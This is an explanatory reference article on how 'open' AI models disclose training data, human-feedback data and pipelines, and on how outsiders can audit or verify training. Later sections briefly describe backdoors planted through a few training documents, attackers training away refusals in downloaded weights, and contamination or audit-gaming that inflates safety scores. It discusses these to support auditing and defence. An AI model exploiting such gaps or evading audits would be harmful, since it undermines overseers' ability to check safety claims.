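# Undisclosed training data, unpublished human-feedback data and missing peer review in AI models called open

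## What goes into a language model and what "open" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The predictions depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others let anyone download the weights, and people commonly call these models open, or even open source. In AI, "open source" mostly means open weights, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

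The weights are the final product of a long process, and a developer can publish them while withholding nearly everything that went into them. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) note in *Apertus 1.5* that this is the usual practice even for the strongest downloadable models. This matters for safety because developers make claims about the process, for example that they removed dangerous material from the training text or taught the model to refuse certain requests. Outsiders need more than the weights to check such claims.

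An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training pipeline, meaning the developer's code, settings and records for processing the data and training the model.

### From web pages to a base model

The stages are easiest to follow in a model whose makers published them. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in late 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (here, the same as weights). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they built the model.

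They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English, leaving about 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced the number to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages, such as headers and footers, from within the remaining documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number.

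The Olmo 3 team then made several judgements that a description such as "public web data" would leave out. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and used a small classifier to score each page for quality. The classifier had learned from good examples, taken from certain collections of questions and answers and chatbot conversations, and bad examples, taken from a sample of web text, so a high score meant that a page resembled the good examples. The team included high-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data and removed the lowest-scoring ones. To set the share of each topic, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on test tasks, and calculated which mixture should do best. That mixture heavily favoured science and software.

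Web pages made up 76% of the final mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs accounted for 14%, after a separate filter had removed documents that exposed people's private information. Most of the rest was computer code and mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks accounted for 0.04%.

In pretraining, the model learns from this text by predicting the next token. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely, repeating this across the whole mixture. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Other AI models, including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, wrote much of that material, so a full account of Olmo 3's data would have to include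 models whose own training data are secret. A final stage of training on long documents completed the base model. The whole process took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 specialised processors.

### Teaching the model to answer

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model to imitate good answers to example requests.

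Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to teach a model which of two passable answers is better, which imitation does not do. The developer has the model write two or more answers to the same prompt. Annotators, who are usually paid, mark the answer they prefer, following written guidelines on matters such as how to weigh helpfulness against risk. Their choices form the preference data. Training requires far more judgements than people could supply, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely it is that an annotator would have picked the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, normally with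 a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

Much of what users take for a model's character, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage, as do some of its faults. The model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so if the annotators favored confident or flattering answers, it will learn to give those.

Newer training recipes differ from this scheme. Olmo 3's developers used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. They then used reinforcement learning in which, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, the reward comes from checking the answer. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues had a model, not people, grade candidate answers against a written rubric, and built their preference pairs from the grades. To learn whose preferences shaped such a model, an outsider needs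 to see the rubric and know which model did the grading.

Before releasing a model, the developer tests it and usually writes a model card or system card summarizing the model's uses, tests and limits. Many developers also write a technical report. They publish these documents themselves, often without peer review, the process in which independent experts examine a manuscript and can demand changes before a journal or conference accepts it.

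| Stage | What the developer does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers web pages, papers and code | Source lists, dates, licences |
| Filtering and mixing | Removes, scores and weights documents | Filtering code, classifiers, the filtered corpus |
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict the next token | Training code and settings, logs, checkpoints |
| Instruction tuning | Trains it on example answers | The examples and the instructions for writing them |
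| RLHF or a variant | Trains it towards preferred answers | Annotator guidelines or rubrics, preference data, reward model |
| Testing and release | Measures the model and describes it | Evaluation records, model card, paper, final weights |

### Who publishes what

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute released material from every training stage: the data mixtures, the larger pools it drew them from, code, logs, intermediate checkpoints and post-training data. But Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the published mixtures are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. Repeating the work would also be expensive, since Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour.

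A few other projects work the same way. Apertus 1.5, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released in October 2026, comes with its instruction-tuning data, preference pairs and a charter of the principles behind its behaviour. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model, trained on AMD's chips and released with checkpoints from each major stage of training.

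None of these is among the strongest downloadable models, which come mainly from China. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly ninety times as many as the larger Olmo 3. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) lists the contents of the release as the weights, a technical report and key infrastructure used in training, but does not list training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, was Kimi K3's nearest rival that summer, and in November Moonshot released the still larger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, reported in autumn that leading open models lagged closed models with similar scores by two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news item.

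Releasing a model's weights for free can benefit a company commercially. Demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days of its launch, and Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that free weights let other companies meet some of the demand by running the model on their own machines. American firms publish weights too. According to a contributor to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a European discussion thread, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 under a licence with commercial restrictions.

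### The dispute over the word

"Open source" had a settled meaning long before language models. It rests on four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Studying and modifying a program depend on having its source code, the human-written text that a computer turns into the program it runs. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the Open Source Definition since 1998, therefore requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify.

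A language model has no source code in that sense, because programmers write the code that trains it but no one writes its behaviour line by line. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, which sets out what a developer must release so that people can exercise the four freedoms. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This information must include a complete description of all the training data, covering their origin, selection, labelling and filtering. It must also list the data that are publicly available and the data that third parties supply, including for a fee, and where to get them.

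The definition does not require developers to share the data themselves. The Initiative confused this point in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, where it writes that data anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared". The definition's text contains no such clause, and a developer could satisfy its wording by listing where to find the data.

Volunteers tested the draft definition on existing models. Five passed, including an early version of OLMo, Google's T5 and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because components were missing or their legal terms were incompatible with the definition.

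Critics thought the definition was too lenient. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a model if its makers may withhold the training set. He blamed the Initiative's decision that a definition would be pointless if no existing system could meet it. Yet he was not certain that publicly available, freely licensed training sets are the only acceptable answer. He expected the question to take at least a decade to settle and wanted the Initiative to call its text recommendations until then.

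Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who had surveyed more than 45 supposedly open models, had a more practical worry about open-washing, which means claiming the benefits of the word "open" while withholding most of what openness would require. They argued that a definition that is vague about data invites this, because data are where developers disclose least. One of them made the case on the Initiative's forum, in the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*.

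The Initiative's reply is largely a legal one. Hospitals cannot publish patients' records. Laws that allow a developer to train on a text often forbid sharing the text. Some Indigenous communities protect their knowledge by rules that do not fit open licences, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while proprietary developers trained on whatever they liked. It adds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the raw data, and that its volunteer groups ranked the training and data-processing code as more important for modifying a model.

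This answer is decent for modifying a model but poor for studying one. The Initiative partly concedes this in the same document, writing that "Training data is important for studying modern machine learning systems". A researcher can learn from a description that the developer removed test questions from the training text, but needs the text itself to check whether the removal worked. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from research on reinforcement learning, where the standard practice is to experiment on open-weight models with undisclosed training data. They warn that if those data already contain the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise a model's scores as much as correct ones do, and the experimenter may credit the method with an improvement it did not cause.

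The legal argument has also weakened somewhat since 2024. Apertus 1.5 was trained only on openly available data, and its developers honoured website owners' opt-outs even for pages collected before the owners had objected. The French company Pleias now offers a collection of about 2.27 trillion tokens that it describes as public domain or permissively licensed. That is well under half of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, but the niche no longer seems "tiny". None of this helps with medical records, where the Initiative's case remains strong.

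### One threshold or many

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wanted to replace the single test with graded scores for each component of a model. They argued that a yes-or-no definition gives corporate lobbyists a single point to target. The Initiative's side replied in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that grades help open-washers, since any company can then claim to be somewhat open. Both sides were trying to prevent open-washing. The dispute mattered more by then because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some obligations.

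In *An explanation of why there is no "degree of open"*, another post on the forum, the Initiative's representative compared a restricted model to a prisoner who may walk in the yard for an hour a day. That prisoner is less confined than one chained to a wall, but is not free. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also welcomed the definition for treating open source as binary. The prisoner analogy holds for licences, which either grant a permission or do not. It fits study less well, because a researcher can learn something from the weights and code, and a good deal more with the data as well.

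Few people have endorsed the definition. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) counts 25 organisations and 170 individuals. OpenUK is hardly neutral, as it backed Meta's launch of Llama 2 and prefers graded measures of openness. FOSS Force (2025) found that two critics, OpenUK's chief executive Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, remained unpersuaded a year after the new definition appeared.

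Governments then took up the question. On 29 May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7 countries approved a non-binding text in Paris, the G7 *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026). "The openness of an AI is not binary", they wrote, and they asked that anyone who describes an AI as open should at least state which components are available. They proposed four labels:

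| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Released | Released | Released in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Released | Released | Released, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; then a detailed description | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Open source |
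| Weights Available AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

On these terms, Muse Spark Open is "Weights Available", and Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence are "Open Weights". Olmo 3 belongs at or near the top. Apertus 1.5 is hard to classify because it has an Apache licence and published data, but people who download the model must first accept an acceptable-use policy.

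The Initiative, which had said that it "unequivocally refutes" the idea of openness as a spectrum, spent three months helping to draft this text. It acknowledges in *Open Source Initiative Helps G7 Deliver Vision On AI Openness* (2026) that the ministers' "Open Source AI" category is stricter about data than the 2024 definition, because developers may describe their data instead of sharing it only where sharing is impossible. This meets much of the critics' demand, but the ministers named nobody to decide whether a developer's claim that data cannot be shared is true.

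By the summer, with Kimi K3 in the headlines, the argument had moved to whether weights alone were enough. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argued in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that they were not. He called releasing only the weights "open distribution" because a person who downloads them still cannot see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does.

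The Initiative made a similar argument on 16 September in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). It said that open weights let people run a model on their own machines, keep control of their data and adapt the model to their needs. But it said they give only part of the freedom to modify, and do not let anyone study the model fully or verify that its output deserves trust. For that, the Initiative said, people need the code and either the training data or a detailed account of the data. Its example was an experiment on Olmo in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them at each checkpoint. The example is good but fits poorly with the definition it was meant to promote, because by the Initiative's own description the researchers relied on the full training dataset, which the 2024 definition lets a developer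 withhold.

Neither the definition nor the G7 text mentions reward models. Both cover preference data only as a kind of training data, though the definition requires a description of labelling procedures. Neither text makes independent review a condition of any label. The Initiative says in its FAQ that the definition neither guides nor enforces safe or responsible development, and that it will not review individual AI systems. A model can therefore be called "open source" without anyone outside the company having tested its developer's safety claims.

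## What can be checked at each level of access

A label such as "open weights" identifies which materials a developer has released, but not which of the developer's claims outsiders can check with them. One common claim is that a model was never trained on the test questions. This matters because developers publish test scores as evidence that a model is capable or that it refuses dangerous requests, and a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data train-test overlap, or contamination. The claim is hard to check because it concerns something that did not happen, during a process that nobody outside the company observed.

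### Prompts only

At the lowest level of access, an outsider has only a text box. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. They describe three problems with drawing conclusions from such a system.

The versioning problem is that the system being tested changes. On a test of whether a model can recognise prime numbers, performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

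The credit-assignment problem is the difficulty of telling which part of an AI product produced a given behavior. Besides the language model, the product usually includes hidden instructions that the developer places before the user's message, filters on the text going in and out, and sometimes web search or a calculator. If the product refuses to explain how to make a poison, a user cannot tell whether the model learned to refuse or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if the weights leak, because the filter would not come with them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that safeguards around a model can also hide its abilities from people testing whether it is dangerous, and that limits on the number of queries may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics.

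The information-restriction problem is that users see only the text a model produces. A doctor who consulted a model about a diagnosis would want to know how much probability it gave to its second choice. Asking the model for a percentage only produces more text, and that number may not match the probability the model calculated.

Prompting a closed system can still establish a good deal. If it solves a problem, then the problem can be solved, and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. One harmful answer proves that the system can give harmful answers, but an auditor can't rule them out by collecting harmless ones. This limit is central to the case against query-only audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). There are too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor has to guess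 which ones matter. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, and said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

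Query access also has less self-interested defenders. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it yields evidence about the actual system. It also argues that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Query access is better than documentation alone, which may describe a different version or only what the developer intended. But because of the versioning problem, the results stay faithful only until the next unannounced update.

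Prompts can refute the claim that test questions were absent from a system's training data, but they can never confirm it. If the system completes the questions word for word, they were probably in its training data, though a system with web search might have looked them up. If it fails to complete them, training on them may still have raised its score, even if it didn't memorise them well enough to recite.

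### Weights

Someone who downloads the weights can keep a copy that never changes, run it without the developer's filters or hidden instructions, and read off the probability of every possible next token. That deals with most of the problems above. Michaelov and colleagues summarise which kinds of research each sort of model can support:

| Goal of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
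|---|---|---|
| Show that a task is possible at all | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version is fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from the rest of the product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
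| Explain behaviour from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need data or training code |

Access to a model's word probabilities makes finer tests possible. In one example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves", which would be an odd filling but would work, a higher probability than "water", which would not work. With text output alone, the researcher sees only the model's most probable word, which may be neither.

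Being able to download a model also makes studies easier to repeat. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise social scientists to start with small, open models, because researchers can't reliably replicate a finding unless they can reproduce the task behind it. Downloading the same model doesn't quite guarantee this. Hardware, software versions and the precision at which a computer stores the weights can all change the output, so researchers need to report those too.

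Access to the weights mainly helps safety work by letting auditors look for evidence that a failure will not occur, as well as for the failure itself. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model does not seem to do this. With the weights, the auditor can record the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation, and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. Auditors can also train the model a little further on new examples to find out whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed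 it.

The terms for these levels of access vary, which makes audit reports harder to read. Casper and colleagues count the ability to train the model further as "white-box", or full, access to the system, while *Expanding External Access* counts it as "grey-box", or partial, access. Casper and colleagues are right that a report should spell out what the auditors could do.

None of this settles the claim about test questions. A researcher can calculate the probability a model assigns to each question, and a surprisingly high figure suggests memorisation, but statistical tests based on this have serious limits, which are discussed in a later section. The table's "Yes" for measuring behaviour also needs qualifying because, as Michaelov and colleagues themselves note, unknown overlap between training and test data can badly distort a result. An open-weight model's score reliably shows how it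 did on the test, but not whether it could do as well on questions it had never seen.

Researchers can get around undisclosed training data by writing new test questions after the weights are public. Stoltz and colleagues similarly advise social scientists to build small benchmarks for their own task rather than rely on the famous ones. New questions give a fair estimate of a model's ability, but they don't show whether the developer's published score was honest.

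### Training data

When training data are public, anyone can search them for benchmark questions. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) doubt most of the security benefits that people attribute to openness, but in *Can Open Be Too Open?* they accept this one, noting that users of a closed model have no way to know whether it was trained on those questions. Data access also lets auditors trace a model's faults to particular documents, look for signs that someone planted material to manipulate the model, and judge whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully.

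A search of the training data can cover only what the developer released. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and the pages at those addresses can change or disappear. Others publish most of the data and withhold the rest, as NVIDIA did with its Nemotron 3 models because it lacked the right to redistribute some of the material. Most of the data is enough for many purposes, but it can't show that a model was never trained on a particular test, because the whole test could be in the withheld part. A benchmark of several thousand short questions would fit many times over into 0.01% of a trillion-token corpus.

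A search for matching words will also miss test questions that have been reworded or translated. Training text written by other models, which even Olmo 3 used, is a particular worry because a model that had memorised a test could produce close variants of its questions. Zingg and colleagues also cite evidence that a model trained on another model's output can inherit traits from it.

### The training pipeline

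The code and records show what the developer did with the data. An outsider can read the program that was supposed to remove test questions, rerun it, and see which ones it missed. Training logs show which documents were used more than once and in what order. The order matters because a manipulated sequence can corrupt a model even when each document looks harmless. Checkpoints saved during training let researchers study when an ability appeared and what data the model had just been trained on.

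The records also help auditors check safety claims. Casper and colleagues point out that when a developer says it has fixed a dangerous behaviour, auditors can judge the fix much better if they have the data used for it and the model's weights from before and after. If auditors learn that the people who rated the answers were unrepresentative, they know which biases to look for. Internal test results show how the developer responded when it found a problem.

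Developers do not always release these materials in the order followed here. Zingg and colleagues classify Spain's ALIA models as having open weights and an open pipeline but closed data, and Zyphra's Zamba2 models as having open weights and data but a closed pipeline. Like a written description, a pipeline without data cannot show whether any test questions got past the filter.

With everything published, an outsider can check the claim against the whole of the developer's record. What remains is whether the record is true.

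### What full release leaves to trust

Zingg and colleagues argue that users of a fully open large language model still have to trust that the published weights came from the published data and code, because there is no practical way to check. People often expect such a model to be trustworthy in the way that open-source software can be. With software, a user can compile the published code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program the developer distributes.

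Checking a model by retraining it is difficult because training is not exactly repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in its last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most models, splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware. Two runs with the same data and code therefore end with different weights. Someone who retrained a model could not tell whether a discrepancy came from rounding or from a file that the developer had left out of the release.

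Even when a model's training data is published, few people could afford to retrain the model. The larger Olmo 3 cost millions of dollars, and it is small beside the strongest downloadable models. The corpora are also too large to inspect closely, by hand or by machine, so a few planted documents could easily go unnoticed. A handful can be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Even an investigator who found a planted document might not be able to say who planted it, since the developer could have collected it innocently from the web.

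A developer could train on the test questions, delete them from the published corpus and have a fair chance of not being caught. Zingg and colleagues dispute the claim that openness deters cheating through the risk of being caught, because the deterrent is only as strong as the chance of detection, which is low.

Their argument is sound, but it sets a demanding standard because it assumes a developer who lies. Public tests circulate on the web and can end up in a training corpus by accident. If a careless developer publishes that corpus, outsiders can find the tests in it. A dishonest developer has to keep the data, code, logs and checkpoints consistent with each other while outsiders retrain parts of the run to see whether they roughly match. Full release is therefore useful for catching accidents and making fraud harder, but it falls far short of proof.

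### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have tried to supply the missing proof in several ways. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the developer keep a log. Each training step subtracts from the weights a correction calculated from the latest batch of data:

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *η* ∇*L*(*W*ₜ)

Here *W* stands for the weights, *L* for the model's error on the batch, ∇*L* for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and *η* for the step size. Every *k* steps, the developer saves the weights and records which data came next. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next *k* steps on the same data, and measures the distance between the result and the next saved copy. The two will not match exactly because of rounding, so the verifier accepts any distance below a threshold *δ*, which must be larger than the rounding noise but much smaller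 than the distance between two separate training runs. The verifier repeats only some of the steps to save money.

Jia and colleagues presented evidence that faking such a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included several of the method's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that it can take less. The method tolerates noise and checks only some of the steps, and both leave room for false entries. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how deep learning works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as future work. The method is also poorly suited to detecting undisclosed data, because its inventors wanted to settle who owned a stolen model and to check work sent to other computers,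 and neither task requires showing that no extra data was used.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, offer far stronger guarantees. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The developer then produces a mathematical proof that a stated computation on the committed material gives a stated result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less.

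The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme named ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' queries with further proofs. An auditor could in principle check a claim about test questions by asking how many the dataset contains, and get a trustworthy answer while the data stayed secret.

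These proofs are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proof must cover every intermediate number in the calculation, using exact integer arithmetic, which AI chips were not built for. At that ratio, proving a run like Olmo 3's 47 days of training would take about 129 years on a comparable amount of hardware. The ratio should be even higher for full training, because the light form of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model.

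*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove how a finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds on a passage of 512 tokens. The proof does not cover the training data, but if the auditor writes new questions after the developer has committed to the weights, the model cannot have trained on them. A developer could therefore prove an uncontaminated score while keeping the weights secret, though this would not make the model's older scores more credible.

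Attested training relies on hardware instead. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip takes a fingerprint of the code loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the training code runs there and records fingerprints of the data it reads and the weights it produces, the signed report links the code, data and weights. The public can then compare the fingerprints with the published files, which is why Zingg and colleagues count this as a benefit specific to open models. Users would have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and trust that nobody had found a way into the sealed area.

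So far, researchers have done this only for small models and for fine-tuning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train today's large models on one machine, let alone inside its sealed area. It proposes training normally while recording fingerprints, then recomputing selected parts inside the sealed area, so the assurance depends on which parts the customer selects. The hardware is improving. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's system now encrypts the links between a machine's graphics processors as well as the memory. Of the three methods, this one looks the most likely to become usable for large models soon.

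### A run that anyone can replay

In September 2026 the company Gensyn made model training exactly repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library of mathematical operations, RepOps, that gives identical results on NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors and on ordinary computer processors. It adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also removes smaller differences between chips, such as whether they round extremely small numbers to zero, by making every machine do what the least capable one does. Random choices depend only on a published seed and a position in the sequence. The order of the training documents depends on the seed and the list of data files, so it does not change with the number of machines.

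Gensyn used this library to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days on 48 processors. The company released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer, by running the 48 processors' parallel calculations one after another, and check whether the fingerprint matches. The match has to be exact, so there is no threshold *δ* to exploit.

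Donaghy and colleagues report that training OPEN-1B was about five times slower than with standard software on the same machines. Their throughput figures imply that it was closer to seven times slower when the time spent fingerprinting each step is included. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth as much data as the Allen Institute had used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A fivefold slowdown would have raised the cost of the larger Olmo 3 to about $14 million, which is a lot for a non-profit, though perhaps not for the companies that make the strongest models.

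Auditing also takes a lot of computing time. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 processors, so replaying it would take one of those processors roughly 20 minutes, and replaying the whole run would take more than three and a half years. Gensyn's solution is to have many volunteers certify different steps. The chance of catching tampering depends heavily on how many steps are replayed. If a developer had slipped test questions into ten of the 80,957 steps, auditors who replayed 1,000 steps at random would have about a 12% chance of hitting one of them. For a 95% chance, they would need to replay about 21,000.

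If auditors cover the training run, they can be sure that the published data, and no other data, produced the weights. Anyone can then check the claim about test questions, and prove the result, by searching the public corpus. OPEN-1B's makers do not seem to have done much to make the claim true of their own model. Their filters kept the more educational pages from one web collection, restricted code by licence and file size, and dropped empty documents. None of the filters looked for test questions, so the team relied on whatever the makers of the original collections had removed.

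An auditor can be certain which documents went into the model, but Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can also be certain which biases may be present. It is still difficult to work out what a model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, and a backdoor hidden in published data would pass the audit. RepOps itself is proprietary, which is awkward for a process meant to replace trust. OPEN-1B is also only a base model. If developers extended the method to RLHF, a replay could confirm that the training used a particular file of judgements, but not that the annotators followed their instructions.

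### The security argument for withholding

Zingg and colleagues add that openness can help attackers. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals and then use it unmonitored. Weaknesses that people find by studying one model's internals sometimes exist in other models too. An attacker who knows the training data and filters can work out where a model's defences are likely to be weak.

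The usual reply is that openness also helps defenders, as it does in software, where they can find and fix the same weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It does help them in AI, since much of what researchers know about the vulnerabilities of language models, including closed ones, comes from experiments on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors find more with fuller access. Open data and code help researchers improve the filtering of dangerous material before training, which is one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are released.

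Zingg and colleagues accept this but think attackers currently gain more, because defenders cannot easily use what they find. Quick fixes to a model are unreliable and retraining is expensive. Old copies stay in circulation, and a person who wants to use a model to hurt others has no reason to install the safer version.

However, most of that argument is about weights. A developer who has already released the weights cannot undo the danger by keeping the data secret. Secrecy only keeps attackers from getting the additional help that the data and pipeline would provide, and Zingg and colleagues list measuring that help as a task for future research. A developer might reasonably hold back the documents that its filter removed for being dangerous. But security is a weak reason for withholding an entire corpus, and the legal and commercial motives discussed later in this reference explain the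 practice better.

Developers with something to protect can show it to auditors without publishing it, and Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or write their tests on a mock dataset and have the developer run them on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. There they would follow confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors.

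An auditor in such a room could search a secret corpus for test questions, but would still need to establish that the model was trained on that corpus. Zingg and colleagues warn that parts of an official audit might concern data the developer never used. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access to the leading companies' models still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending queries.

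## Surveys of what developers publish

Developers decide how much outsiders can see, so assessing a model's openness starts with checking what its developer has published and what is missing. Several teams have done this systematically since 2023. They measure openness differently and their rankings sometimes conflict, but developers score poorly on training data in every survey.

### The first open alternatives to ChatGPT

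Within months of OpenAI launching ChatGPT in late 2022, research groups and companies were releasing similar chatbots that they called open. In June 2023, three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared 15 of them in *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), rating each as open, partial or closed on 13 features. Five features concerned what an outsider could obtain: the source code, the base model's training data, the base model's weights, the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the weights RLHF produced. Six concerned documentation, including the licence, a preprint (a paper posted without peer review), a peer-reviewed paper and a data sheet (a structured description of a dataset). The other two were whether people could install the system as a software package and whether they could call it from their own programs.

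Three gaps recurred among the projects surveyed. Many projects built on another organisation's base model and inherited its undocumented data, often taken from the web and often of doubtful legality. Such a team could publish all its own work and still not know what data its model had been trained on. At most half of the projects shared their human-feedback (RLHF) data. No system was described in a peer-reviewed paper, but this gap is less serious than it looks because most of the projects were no more than six months old and peer review often takes longer than that.

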